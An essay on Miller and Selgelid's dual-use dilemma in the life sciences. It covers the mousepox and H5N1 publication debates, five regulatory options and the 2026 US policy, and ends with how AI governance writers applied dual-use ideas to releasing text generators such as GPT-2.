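# Miller and Selgelid's dual-use dilemma and its use in AI publication ethics

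## What Miller and Selgelid meant by a dual-use dilemma

A dual-use dilemma is the choice people face when some could use the same research to do good and others could use it to do harm. Most of the writing about it concerns the life sciences, where knowing how a disease spreads or kills helps both vaccine makers and anyone who wants a biological weapon. In *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (2007), the philosophers Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid asked which of this research is permissible, when it is acceptable to withhold its results, and who should decide. Other writers have since used this framing in arguments about publishing artificial intelligence research.

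The example they use most is a study from 2001. Australian scientists genetically altered the mousepox virus, hoping to make an infectious contraceptive that would control periodic plagues of mice in parts of the country. The altered virus instead killed the mice, including mice with natural resistance to mousepox and mice the scientists had vaccinated. Mousepox does not endanger people, but it is related to smallpox, and as Selgelid pointed out in *Governance of dual-use research* (2009), people had no defence against smallpox except vaccination. If the same kind of change worked in smallpox, the vaccine might fail. The reviewers and editors at the *Journal of Virology* voiced no concern about misuse before they published the study, and the concern arose only afterwards.

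Later that year, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to US senators and media figures. Twenty-two people caught the disease and five died, according to *Dual-use decision making*, an article that treats the mousepox study and the letters together as the events that brought the dilemma to policymakers' attention. The study had raised the question of what a hostile reader might do with published biology, and the letters made that threat harder to dismiss.

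The US National Research Council set up a committee on the problem, and its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, gave the debate most of its vocabulary. Arms-control specialists had long used "dual use" for civilian technology that also had military applications. The committee applied the phrase to research and named seven classes of "experiments of concern" that it wanted informed scientists to review before anyone carried them out or published them in full. These experiments would show how to make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs, make it more virulent, make it spread more easily, change which species it infects, help it escape diagnosis or detection, or turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon. The committee considered only microbes and expected that the list would have to grow.

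Miller and Selgelid drew on that report, and their own text also began as one. According to a note in the 2008 book edition, it came from a 2006 consultation for the National Security Science and Technology Unit, part of the Australian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. *Science and Engineering Ethics* published it in 2007. This origin explains why the moral theory is rather brief and the text ends with five options for regulation, which can puzzle a reader who expects a philosophy paper.

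### The definition

Miller and Selgelid say the dilemma arises because "one and the same piece of scientific research" can sometimes be used for harm as well as good. They then explain the phrase with three distinctions.

Miller and Selgelid distinguish between research purposes that are good or harmful, military or non-military, and, if military, offensive or protective. Whether a purpose is military does not determine whether it is harmful. A drug company that released a pathogen to sell the cure would have a non-military but harmful purpose. An army that studied how a pathogen travels through the air, to protect people from an enemy about to use it, would have a military purpose and, in a just war, a good one. The older contrast between civilian and military use therefore does not define the moral problem.

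Another distinction separates original users, who do the research or use it as its authors intended, from secondary users, who use it for some other purpose. The remaining distinction is between using a thing as it was designed to be used and using it in some other way. A secondary user can do either. Suppose a scientist, hoping to improve a vaccine, sets out to show how it can fail. An attacker who defeats that vaccine while spreading the disease uses exactly what the experiment was meant to demonstrate, for an end the scientist would abhor. An attacker who applies the technique to a different and deadlier virus makes something new that the experiment was not designed to produce.

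Someone who sets out to build a biological weapon does not face a dual-use dilemma. Miller and Selgelid assume that research aimed at stockpiling or using such weapons is wrong, mainly because weapons of mass destruction inevitably strike civilians. Their clear example of impermissible research is the Soviet programme, which allegedly produced drug-resistant strains of plague and anthrax. A laboratory that recreated one of those strains to find a treatment would be doing dual-use research.

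The well-meaning researcher faces a dilemma because other people may misuse the work. A thief might steal the organism from the laboratory, or another scientist's government might use the findings. The researcher wants neither, but going ahead may make one of them possible. Governments share the problem, since they can fund or stop the work and are responsible for both their citizens' health and their security. The researcher's dilemma depends on scientists being at least partly responsible for foreseeable misuse by strangers, which not everyone accepts. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, uses "scientific isolationism" for the view that scientists may make their decisions without morally appraising how others are likely to use the knowledge, and reports that people said to face dual-use problems have often appealed to it.

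To identify where the dilemmas arise, Miller and Selgelid adopt the seven experiments of concern and add four "other possible categories", making eleven in total: sequencing the genes of pathogens, synthesising pathogens, any experiment with the smallpox virus, and attempts to recover pathogens from the past. These additions change the character of the list more than Miller and Selgelid acknowledge. The original seven are defined by what their results would allow someone to do. Sequencing is a technique, and it usually produces a better diagnostic test or a lead for a new vaccine. It is on the list because a published sequence can also help someone build the organism, but most sequencing work will be harmless. Smallpox is included for a different reason. It no longer exists in nature, so there is no natural outbreak to prepare for. Listing an experiment means that someone should review it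 before it goes ahead, not that it is wrong.

### When the research is permissible

Miller and Selgelid presume that research in biology is permissible unless there is some special reason against it, because knowledge is good in itself and a means to other goods such as health, and because freedom of inquiry is an intrinsic human good. They add that even research rightly called unethical need not always be unlawful.

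The special reason, in dual-use cases, is danger. Miller and Selgelid propose a crude measure of it: take the probability of a bad outcome, "low, medium or high", and multiply it by how bad the outcome would be, for instance in lives lost. They also break the bad outcome into stages, and the stages call for different experts. Whether an experiment might yield a dangerous organism, or the knowledge of how to make one, is a question for biologists. Whether some state or terrorist group would then turn it into a weapon is a question for security experts. How many people would fall ill or die in an attack is a question for public health experts. The authors give no formula, but their account amounts to this:

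expected loss = chance of a dangerous result × chance that someone misuses it × lives lost if they do

Research with a high probability of causing substantial loss of life should presumably not go ahead. In other cases, somebody has to weigh the expected loss against the expected benefit.

No single group of experts can supply every value in the formula. Microbiologists were well placed to judge whether the mousepox result would carry over to smallpox, but they could not judge whether a terrorist could get hold of smallpox, for example from old Soviet stocks. Selgelid observes that detailed information on that is classified and in the hands of intelligence and security experts, "if anyone". The security services may have had an estimate that the scientists lacked, or nobody may have had one.

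A small difference in the probability of misuse can determine whether a project should go ahead. Suppose, as an invented example, that a research project is expected to save 1,000 lives through better treatment, but that misuse of its results would kill 1,000,000 people. If the probability of misuse is 1%, the expected loss is 10,000 lives, ten times the benefit, and the project should stop. If the probability is 0.05%, the expected loss is 500 lives, half the benefit, and the project should go ahead. The expected loss equals the benefit at 0.1%. Nobody can measure the probability of a bioterrorist attack precisely enough to tell whether a project is above or below that threshold. A scale of low, medium and high doesn't solve the problem, because all three probabilities would presumably count as "low", and calculating the expected loss requires a number.

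Uncertainty about the right figure counts against the project. A decision-maker who thought 1% and 0.05% equally likely to be right should use the average, 0.525%, which gives an expected loss of 5,250 lives, clearly enough to reject the project. The pessimistic estimate dominates the sum because the possible loss is so large. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recommends a similar rule of thumb, because underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it. Applied without limit, however, this would condemn much ordinary microbiology, since someone can always make a sufficiently pessimistic guess, and it would leave little of the presumption in favour of research.

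Miller and Selgelid themselves note that weighing only future benefits and losses is arguably one-dimensional, since the rights of people alive now might override future utility, and free inquiry may be a right as well as a means to discoveries. They say they have only "sought to gesture" at the relevant considerations, and the paper offers no general method for cases where respecting a right conflicts with the result of weighing benefits and losses.

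Their other doubt is about the probabilities. They write that risk assessment is supposed to be more than guesswork, yet arguably nobody could realistically have predicted that work on a mouse contraceptive would suggest a way to make vaccine-resistant smallpox. However, the National Research Council's committee thought that scientists could have predicted the increase in virulence from earlier publications, though it found the deaths of vaccinated mice somewhat surprising. And according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, the researchers had told the bodies reviewing their plans that a lethal virus was possible, but thought it unlikely because the mice in earlier tests had been genetically resistant. One of the researchers recalled that neither review body raised any issue beyond routine containment. The researchers knew a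 lethal virus was possible but misjudged how likely it was, and this supports Miller and Selgelid's caution about probabilities better than their own claim of unpredictability does.

Miller and Selgelid also raise a difficulty that better data would not solve, which is that the people involved react to one another. Scientists who learn of a more virulent pathogen may develop a new vaccine, security services may tighten the rules, and terrorists may change their plans in response to both. Estimating the probability of misuse therefore partly means predicting what several parties will do once they know about the research.

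### The third option

Miller and Selgelid argue that an ethical dilemma, such as whether to do research or abandon it, or whether to publish a finding or suppress it, is typically better handled by designing a third option, where possible, than by weighing its two sides more carefully. They call this "designing-in ethics". Their example is to share a finding in a form that does not let readers repeat the experiment, while giving the full method to researchers with security clearance who need it to check the result. Licensing laboratories and DNA synthesisers is a similar suggestion, because it reduces a terrorist's opportunities without restricting what scientists may think about. More generally, extra security may cost money without reducing scientific freedom.

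Research that fits the definition can do both good and harm, but the two can sometimes be separated, because different users may need different parts of a finding. A scientist working on countermeasures may only need to know that a certain vaccine can fail, while an attacker needs to know how to make it fail. In such cases, someone can release the useful part and restrict access to the other, so the dilemma comes from how scientists usually share results.

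Miller and Selgelid concede that sometimes the general idea is the dangerous part and any skilled reader could supply the method. The mousepox experiment seems to be such a case. The technique was in standard textbooks and the new finding was that it worked, so withholding the methods section would have protected very little.

A later episode shows a different problem with withholding information. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not appear to neutralise, and they left out the genetic sequence so as not to help anyone make it. According to Lewis and colleagues, this meant few groups could work on a countermeasure. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism, their tests contradicted the original findings on both how different the sequence was and whether antitoxins worked. The secrecy had protected what seems to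 have been an error. This does not simply count against third options, though, because sharing with other competent laboratories is exactly what Miller and Selgelid recommend, and it exposed the mistake. But the sharing happened late and included too few people.

The third option also partly answers a complaint about the word "dilemma". Edwards, Revill and Bezuidenhout argue in *From cases to capacity?* that presenting the issue as a series of paralysing dilemmas helps make scientists aware of it but is less useful for thinking about governance. That seems a fair criticism of much of the literature, but less so of Miller and Selgelid, who tell readers to get around the dilemma if they can.

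### Whether the definition is good enough

*What is "Dual Use" Research?* (2008) is a short reply to the paper by the bioethicist David Resnik. He praised the paper as an overview but complained that it never clearly defined its most important term. Resnik thought a good definition must be neither too narrow nor too wide. A definition that covers only experiments with dangerous microbes or chemicals would miss work like a 2005 mathematical model of how a terrorist might contaminate the US milk supply with botulinum toxin. The US health department asked the journal not to publish that work, but after hearing the officials' concerns, the editors published it because they judged that it would help public health agencies prevent or limit such an attack. A definition that covers everything someone might conceivably misuse would burden harmless science with paperwork.

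Resnik's complaint is not quite accurate, because Miller and Selgelid do offer a definition. They don't set a threshold, though, which leaves them open to criticism for being both too broad and too narrow. Their general sentence about research with the potential for harm and good covers almost anything. Briggle (2009), in *Tempting Fate*, a review of the book edition, remarks that nearly all knowledge and artefacts can have foreseeable bad effects, and that a pen can be a stabbing weapon. Miller and Selgelid's list of eleven experiments, however, is narrow in the way Resnik describes. The milk model could perhaps count as turning a toxin into a weapon, but it involved no experiment on a pathogen, and a biosafety reviewer using the list might well overlook it.

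Official definitions have the same problem. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity defined "dual-use research of concern" as research that one can reasonably anticipate others could directly misapply to threaten health, agriculture, the environment and so on. Resnik asks, but leaves others to answer, what "reasonably anticipate" means (a chance above zero, 5%, 10%?) and how big a threat has to be (one life, a hundred, a million dollars?).

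John Forge took them up in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"* (2009). He separates three kinds of thing that people call dual use: research, the technologies it produces, and artefacts such as fertiliser that can go into a bomb. He argues that the mere possibility of bad use should not be enough, because the category would then be unmanageably large. On his definition, an item is dual use if there is a sufficiently high risk that someone can use it to design or produce a weapon, or a sufficiently great threat that someone can use it in an improvised one, provided that weapons were not its intended or primary purpose. The risk and the threat depend on who is around and what they want and can do, so the classification varies with time and place. For example, Forge suggests in a footnote that scissors are dual use from the airport security screen until the traveller walks out of baggage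 claim.

The classification also depends on values, so two people could agree on every fact about a project and still classify it differently. Forge counts all weapons innovation as a bad use, even when a friendly state does it for national defence. Miller and Selgelid accept that some military purposes are good, though they too reject biological weapons held for defence.

I think most readers would agree that Forge's proposal is an improvement, because it covers the milk model without also covering every pen and textbook. It depends on whether anyone is likely to use the item, whatever discipline it comes from. But Forge uses the word "sufficiently" where Resnik wanted a number, and he admits that it "remains to be seen" how far the definition meets the challenge. Under the older wording, a biologist could at least tell from the content of an experiment whether it might be dual use, but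 under Forge's the biologist has to estimate the intentions and abilities of hostile groups, which is the same estimate that the probability calculation lacked. The classification can also change after publication, since a paper that poses no real risk this year may pose one in ten years, when the equipment is cheaper. By then the paper can't be unpublished. Forge himself points out that a failure to control the supply of a material need not be permanent, whereas knowledge of how to make a weapon can't be taken back once it is released.

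Douglas instead holds that a dual-use problem arises only when the risk of bad use is high enough to make it unclear whether the scientist may permissibly continue. This threshold fits the word "dilemma" well and requires no numerical cutoff. But it is of little help to a committee that wants a definition for deciding which projects deserve moral scrutiny, because the committee would have to do some of that scrutiny to apply it.

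The microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (2015), concluded that the dual-use concept had failed to clearly distinguish the research that might need extra scrutiny. However, *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research*, a 2025 article addressed to Latin American scientists, still defines the dilemma in terms of a single piece of work with good and harmful applications, and divides the people involved into the original researchers and those who later put the work to other uses.

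## Whether to publish, and who should decide: the five options

After finishing a dual-use experiment, a researcher still has to decide whether to tell anyone about it. Biologists have traditionally published almost everything, whereas nuclear discoveries that bear on weapons are "born classified", or secret from the start. Miller and Selgelid find this contrast ironic, because biological weapons are much easier to make than nuclear ones. They suspect that biology is more open because the same discovery often helps both doctors and attackers, while a discovery about nuclear weapons seldom has an obvious civilian benefit. They add that secrecy may be less feasible when a weapon is easy to make, and that it can delay work on countermeasures.

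### When censorship is justified

Miller and Selgelid begin their case for free publication with the human right to freedom of intellectual inquiry. Nobody can fully exercise this right alone, because inquiry involves presenting claims to others who can test them. They therefore describe it as a right to seek the truth by reasoning with others, so anyone who stops a scientist from communicating a result interferes with the inquiry itself.

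They see the university as the institution that embodies this right. A government may not end a line of research there because the findings would be unwelcome, just as it may not tell judges to decide cases in the national interest. The High Court of Australia, they argue, was entitled to uphold Aboriginal land rights in the Mabo case even if the decision harmed the economy. Similarly, Australian academics may publish research on politics in China or Indonesia even if it damages diplomatic relations.

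However, other human rights can override free inquiry, above all the right to life. Miller and Selgelid think this will rarely happen in most academic fields, but they treat synthetic biology and related areas as a special case because misuse could kill many people. Even there, a censor has to show that the particular result carries a high risk, not just that terrorists might misuse biology in general. The risk might be high, for example, because the result concerns a virulent, easily transmissible pathogen that someone could readily turn into a weapon.

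This argument gives publication only limited protection. A right to reason with others does not obviously include a right to reason with everyone, and a scientist who can discuss the full result only with vetted colleagues has lost something but can still inquire. The appeal to the right to life is also incomplete, because it is most convincing when the danger is nearly certain. Miller and Selgelid speak of "clear and present dangers" when they defend the government's duty to step in, and the mousepox result hardly posed one. People might have died if a stranger had obtained smallpox and chosen to use it, so anyone who invokes the right to life still has to estimate how likely that was.

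Many scientists also defend openness because they think science can't progress without it. If a journal omits the methods, other laboratories can't repeat the experiment, and a discovery may never reach people in another field who could use it. Miller and Selgelid reply that openness is a matter of degree and that science has never been completely open. Nuclear physics has a long history of censorship, companies keep trade secrets, and funders determine much of what gets studied, yet science has advanced quickly. They admit that this doesn't prove much, since nuclear physics arguably depended on the freely published work of Einstein and others, and science might have advanced faster with fewer restrictions. But to rule out all censorship, a defender of openness would have to show that scientific progress outweighs public health and security whenever they conflict, which is hard to believe.

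Suppose a researcher discovers a simple way to make another microbe spread as easily as smallpox, kill as often and be as hard to treat. Miller and Selgelid would keep the method from the public at least until a vaccine or treatment was widely available, but would share it in confidence with the scientists developing one. They call it "frankly, indefensible" to publish when doing so would clearly cause many deaths and far more harm than good. That seems right, but people usually disagree about the facts that are stipulated in this example. Ian Ramshaw, one of the mousepox researchers, objected that censorship comes too late because the literature already contains enough to help a determined attacker. Miller and Selgelid answer that perhaps nobody has yet published anything as dangerous as their imaginary discovery, and that a fact buried in a journal is less dangerous than a book that collects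 such facts and explains their use in weapons.

Miller and Selgelid divide dual-use publications into two tiers to decide which results need restricting. First-tier research can be used directly to cause harm. They include the mousepox study, because someone could use exactly the same technique on smallpox, and the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, from which a laboratory could rebuild the virus. Second-tier research needs much more work before anyone could do harm with it. Their example is the demonstration that scientists can engineer viruses to carry antibodies that suppress immune responses. That work was originally meant to prevent graft rejection, and an attacker would need to do a lot more research to turn it into an infectious weapon. Only first-tier findings might need censorship, or publication in a form that wouldn't let readers replicate them.

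The distinction is useful, but it is based only on how much science remains to be done. The mousepox and 1918 papers are both first-tier, yet an attacker with the mousepox paper would still need smallpox, which officially exists in just two laboratories, while an attacker with the 1918 sequence could build the virus. A finding can also move up a tier when other scientists publish the missing steps, even if none of their papers looks dangerous by itself.

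### The five options

By 2003 many scientific editors had accepted that they might sometimes have to withhold a paper. In a joint statement that appeared in *Science*, *Nature* and other journals, a group of editors and authors agreed that when the potential harm of publication outweighs its benefits, the paper "should be modified or not be published". Miller and Selgelid observe that the statement gives no reason to think editors are good judges of security risks. They therefore set out five regulatory systems, from the least to the most restrictive, and compare them on six decisions. (Option 3 in this list is a regulatory system, and is unrelated to the "third option" of sharing a result only with vetted researchers.)

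| Decision | 1. Autonomy of the individual scientist | 2. Institutional control | 3. Institutional and governmental control | 4. An independent authority | 5. Governmental control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who permits research | The researcher | Universities: institutional biosafety committee. Companies and government centres: the institution | Universities: institutional biosafety committee. Companies and government centres: the institution | The independent authority, with biosafety committees handling most cases | Government, with biosafety committees handling most cases |
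| Physical security | Left to researchers and laboratories | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Licensing of dual-use technology | None | None | Mandatory, through a body independent of government | Mandatory, possibly through the same authority | Mandatory, through government |
| Training | Left to researchers | Voluntary, with government encouragement | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
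| Personnel checks | None | None required | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Who controls dissemination | Researchers and editors | Universities: researchers and editors. Companies and government centres: the institution | Universities: researchers and editors. Companies and government centres: the institution | The independent authority | Government |

Miller and Selgelid reject leaving the decision to the individual scientist because it does nothing about the dual-use problem. They cite the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service conducted unethical research on people with syphilis for forty years, as evidence that scientists don't always govern themselves well. Even conscientious scientists are not security experts, and they can't see classified information about, for example, who might possess the smallpox virus. Scientists also have career reasons to publish. A government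 that left everything to them would neglect its duty to protect its citizens.

The problem with full governmental control is that governments arguably value security too highly and tend to extend their own control. They may also want dual-use research done but its results kept secret, which could make others suspect a weapons programme. Miller and Selgelid think less drastic systems can provide most of the same security.

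Miller and Selgelid reject institutional control because it has no mandatory licensing, training or personnel checks, and no advantage over combined institutional and governmental control that would make up for this.

The two remaining options are combined institutional and governmental control, and an independent authority. The authority would consist of scientists, security experts with the highest feasible clearance, and ethicists. It could overrule any biosafety committee, and researchers would have to submit unexpected dual-use findings as well as proposals. Government could not ordinarily overturn its decisions, but the authority would have to follow government regulations, so its independence would depend a good deal on those regulations. The system would cost money, and it might drive scientists away from important topics, since they would learn only after doing the work whether they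 could publish it. Miller and Selgelid consider both systems feasible and ethically justifiable, but see no decisive reason to prefer either until someone has designed them in more detail.

### What the two surviving options disagree about

The main difference between the two systems would remain even if both were described in more detail. The independent authority can stop a university scientist or an editor from publishing, whereas under institutional and governmental control they can publish whatever they like. Miller and Selgelid argue at length that censorship is sometimes justified, yet they endorse the two systems as equally acceptable even though only one of them can censor university research.

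Miller and Selgelid's objections to individual autonomy also apply to institutional and governmental control. They concede that under this option scientists would still lack classified information, still face pressure to publish, and be "at liberty to give in to this pressure". If these are good reasons to reject individual autonomy, it is not clear why they count for so little against this option.

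One possible defence is that the other safeguards make publication less dangerous. A biosafety committee would stop the worst projects before they produced anything, and licensing would keep equipment away from attackers. These safeguards help, but a committee can't stop an unexpected result like the mousepox one. Licensing works only where a government can enforce it, while people anywhere can read a published paper. Miller and Selgelid note that rules on gene synthesis would be much harder to enforce in China and India than in Western countries.

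The debate about self-regulation continued after Miller and Selgelid's paper. Resnik has defended self-regulation, while Selgelid favours a panel that combines scientific and security expertise. The National Research Council's committee had already supported self-regulation, and the American Medical Association held that physician-researchers were arguably best placed to assess how others might misapply their work. The editors' defensible decision to publish the milk-supply paper supports Resnik's side. But they could only judge what officials were able to tell them, and Selgelid's panel could in principle see the information officials couldn't share. A panel can't supply evidence that nobody has, however. If the intelligence services don't know whether a terrorist group can get hold of smallpox, adding their officers to the panel won't resolve the uncertainty.

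Some scientists would reject the whole discussion because they think it isn't for them to judge what other people do with knowledge. Douglas examines whether anything could justify this view. His title suggests one possible justification, a division of moral labour in which scientists produce knowledge and somebody else deals with its uses. Such divisions are common and often sensible (a defence lawyer doesn't also have to act as the judge), but they work only if somebody does the other part of the job. Under institutional and governmental control, only the authors and editors decide whether a university's findings should appear, so if they ignore the likely uses, nobody considers those uses before publication.

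### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

A few years later, two papers on H5N1 bird flu tested the third option. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it did not spread easily between humans. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, both with US government funding, each made a virus that had bird flu's H5 surface protein and could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people. The groups wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic and which mutations to watch for. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. Imperiale and Casadevall wrote in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018) that such experiments "crystallized" the problem of dual-use research of concern.

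In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Under its proposal, the government would arrange access to those details for researchers and health officials with a legitimate need. Miller and Selgelid had suggested almost exactly this for first-tier findings. The board could only advise, but the journals held the papers back while they waited to see whether the government could arrange such access. In January 2012 leading flu researchers began a voluntary pause in this kind of work, which lasted about a year.

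Nobody managed to set up the arrangement. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, hold the withheld material, and keep it from leaking once laboratories and health ministries in many countries had it. US export-control and freedom-of-information laws made selective sharing even harder. The people with the best claim to the details included those monitoring bird flu in Asia, where the virus was circulating. Fouchier had started from an Indonesian strain, and countries that shared their virus samples would have had good reason to resent being refused the results. He had also already made part of the work public by describing his findings at a conference in Malta.

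In February, most of the experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. In March, the advisory board reviewed revised versions and concluded that they would not immediately enable misuse and that knowing the mutations could help surveillance. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and twelve to six to publish Fouchier's. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*, and it granted one in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's study in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with their methods.

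Redaction failed here even though the authors, the journals and the US government were prepared to try it. It might have worked if a system for sharing the details had already existed, which is a reason to design such systems in advance, as Miller and Selgelid recommend. But it would still have been difficult, because so many people had a legitimate use for the information. Withholding a toxin's sequence from everyone except a few competent laboratories is much easier.

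The advisory board included scientific and security experts, much like the panel Selgelid proposes, yet it reversed its own recommendation within months and split over one of the papers. A panel with the power to decide would have produced a binding answer, but it would have had to choose between the same two views.

### The US rules in 2026

While the board was reconsidering the papers in March 2012, the US government issued its first policy for overseeing dual-use research of concern. It added or revised policies in 2014, 2017 and 2024, and has now replaced all of them. On May 5, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federally funded work that might be "dangerous gain-of-function research" and ordered a new policy. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to infect another species. In June, *Implementation Update*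 (2025), from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, explained to researchers how the agency would terminate or suspend such projects.

The United States Government (2026) issued the new policy on July 20, 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Most of these outcomes resemble the experiments of concern that Miller and Selgelid listed, such as making a vaccine less effective or recreating an extinct pathogen. The policy adds making people, animals or plants more susceptible to an agent. It also covers creating "mirror" organisms, which are built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life.

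The National Research Council's committee wanted someone to review the experiments on the list, but the new policy denies them federal money. The bird flu experiments would presumably be ineligible today, and so would rebuilding the 1918 virus.

Research that could potentially produce one of the outcomes can get funding only after a new review body has checked that it is not prohibited. "Potential" here means experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The mousepox researchers thought a lethal virus was possible but unlikely, so their project might well have passed. But once they saw the result, they would have had to stop work and notify their institution and funder within 24 hours. The prohibition generally does not cover purely computational work, so it would not cover the milk-supply model.

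Researchers can't easily tell in advance what the policy prohibits. According to a footnote, officials should weigh the benefits of research that contributes to medical countermeasures against its possible harms, so a biologist can't tell from the type of experiment alone whether the ban applies, and has to guess how officials will judge it. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the reaction, quotes the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, as worrying that the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, went further and said the policy was meant to chill all research on infectious disease. About half of the 40 projects that remained paused concerned tuberculosis, a slow-spreading, treatable disease. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research,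 tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports the American Society for Microbiology's objection that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

The system combines several of Miller and Selgelid's options. Universities that propose this kind of research must set up a review committee of at least five people, which assesses the risks together with the lead researcher. The case then goes to the national review body, whose members must cover microbiology, security, law enforcement, ethics and other fields. Federal agencies establish this body, government officials can sit on it, and it only makes recommendations to the agency considering the grant, so it resembles the independent authority only on paper. For federally funded research, the system is close to governmental control, with penalties that include losing federal life-science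 funding for up to five years.

Miller and Selgelid worried that private companies might be less reluctant than universities to do dangerous research and would face less oversight. The policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow equivalent procedures, and the government acknowledges that it would need further legislation to stop such research altogether.

The policy is surprisingly mild on publication. A grant can require researchers to warn a publisher before they submit a paper, and universities must avoid releasing information that compromises national security. Beyond that, journals "should consider" setting up review procedures, and editors "could consider" scrutinising such papers more strictly than usual. The government firmly controls which experiments it funds but leaves most decisions about dissemination to authors and editors, as the option of institutional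 and governmental control would. This may be reasonable if the funding rules prevent most dangerous results, but it is less reassuring when a discovery is privately funded or unexpected.

Another set of rules resembles the licensing that Miller and Selgelid proposed. By July 13, 2027, researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that comply with a national screening policy, and by October 11 they will have to buy benchtop synthesisers from such suppliers too, according to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of regulatory changes. These rules make it harder to obtain dangerous material without restricting what anyone may publish. In August 2026 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) also proposed a broader biosafety policy that would strengthen institutional biosafety committees (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026).

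The July policy is not yet fully in operation. One passage gives agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance, and another gives them 180. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter deadline, which fell on November 17, and keeps the suspended projects on hold until the agency has set its own requirements. In its list of changes up to November 16, Harvard Medical School mentions no such guidance and advises institutions to keep watching for it. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees.

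## How writers on AI took up the framing

Most early writers on AI who called their field "dual use" did not take the idea from Miller and Selgelid. The phrase was already in use, as in Ronald Atlas and Malcolm Dando's 2006 article *The dual-use dilemma for the life sciences*. AI researchers could also borrow from computer security, a closer field, where researchers had argued for decades about when to publish a dangerous discovery.

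### From the "Malicious Use" report to GPT-2

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) called AI dual-use in both senses of the term, because it has civilian and military uses and, more broadly, can serve good and harmful ends. The report grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford, and its 26 authors came from universities, the AI company OpenAI and groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation. They wanted AI researchers to consider misuse when choosing what to work on, and to adopt good practices from fields with more experience of the problem, such as computer security.

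*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* described the debate in biology over publishing gain-of-function research as a good model for the discussion AI needed, and suggested that some AI results might need a risk assessment before publication. An appendix listed questions about which norms from other dual-use fields would apply to AI, what problems might be unique to it, and what could be learned from past failures, such as the attempt to control cryptography through export rules. Like encryption, AI consists of algorithms that run on ordinary hardware and have many legitimate uses, so governments might be tempted to control it in the same way. The report advised against this, or at least urged great caution.

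Brundage and colleagues did not cite Miller and Selgelid. They referred readers to volumes edited by Tucker (2012) and Harris (2016) for the history of dual-use governance.

The question became practical in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text in a plausible style. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news, so it held back the larger versions' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. It released increasingly capable versions over the following months while watching for misuse, a policy known as staged release.

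AI researchers disagreed sharply about withholding the model. Some welcomed the caution, while others thought it was futile or a way to get publicity. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, traced much of the disagreement to different beliefs about the risks of both release and restriction, whether restriction would work, and how soon more dangerous systems would arrive. They drew on biology as well as computer security, citing Atlas and Dando on the specialist organisations that classify microorganisms by risk. They too did not cite Miller and Selgelid.

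In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined what participants in the argument over GPT-2 had said and found that computer security had the larger influence. OpenAI described its policy as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, responsible disclosure means telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. OpenAI's critics also drew on computer security, to argue for openness. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to generate fake news, and published the code, arguing that attackers could build their own model anyway and defenders needed to study the threat. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI because he thought such models were not dangerous. When he released his own team's model, he accepted that they were dangerous and argued that this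 was a reason to be more open.

Shevlane and Dafoe cited Lewis and colleagues on information hazards in biotechnology, so the biosecurity literature was reaching AI governance by then. But they did not cite Miller and Selgelid either.

### Applying the bioethics to text generators

Miller's and Selgelid's ideas have entered the debate about text generators mainly through their later individual writing. In a 2018 book, Miller argued that responsibility for preventing misuse can be collective, shared among researchers, institutions, professional bodies and governments. Both recommended a "web of prevention", a set of measures at different points between the research and the eventual harm.

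A text generator fits the 2007 definition. Original users might draft emails or summarise documents with it, while secondary users might post fake reviews in bulk or make an unpopular political view look popular. Miller's later account also covers culpable negligence, which would include someone who carelessly publishes large amounts of machine-written medical advice but means no harm.

There was some early evidence that people would believe GPT-2's output. In *Not Your Father's Bots* (2019), Kreps and McCain gave each of 500 people one of four news articles about the seizure of a North Korean ship. Between 58% and 72% of readers found the three articles written by one of the smaller versions of GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for the original from the *New York Times*. These results are almost no evidence of what current models can do, but they show that the worry about GPT-2 was reasonable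 at the time.

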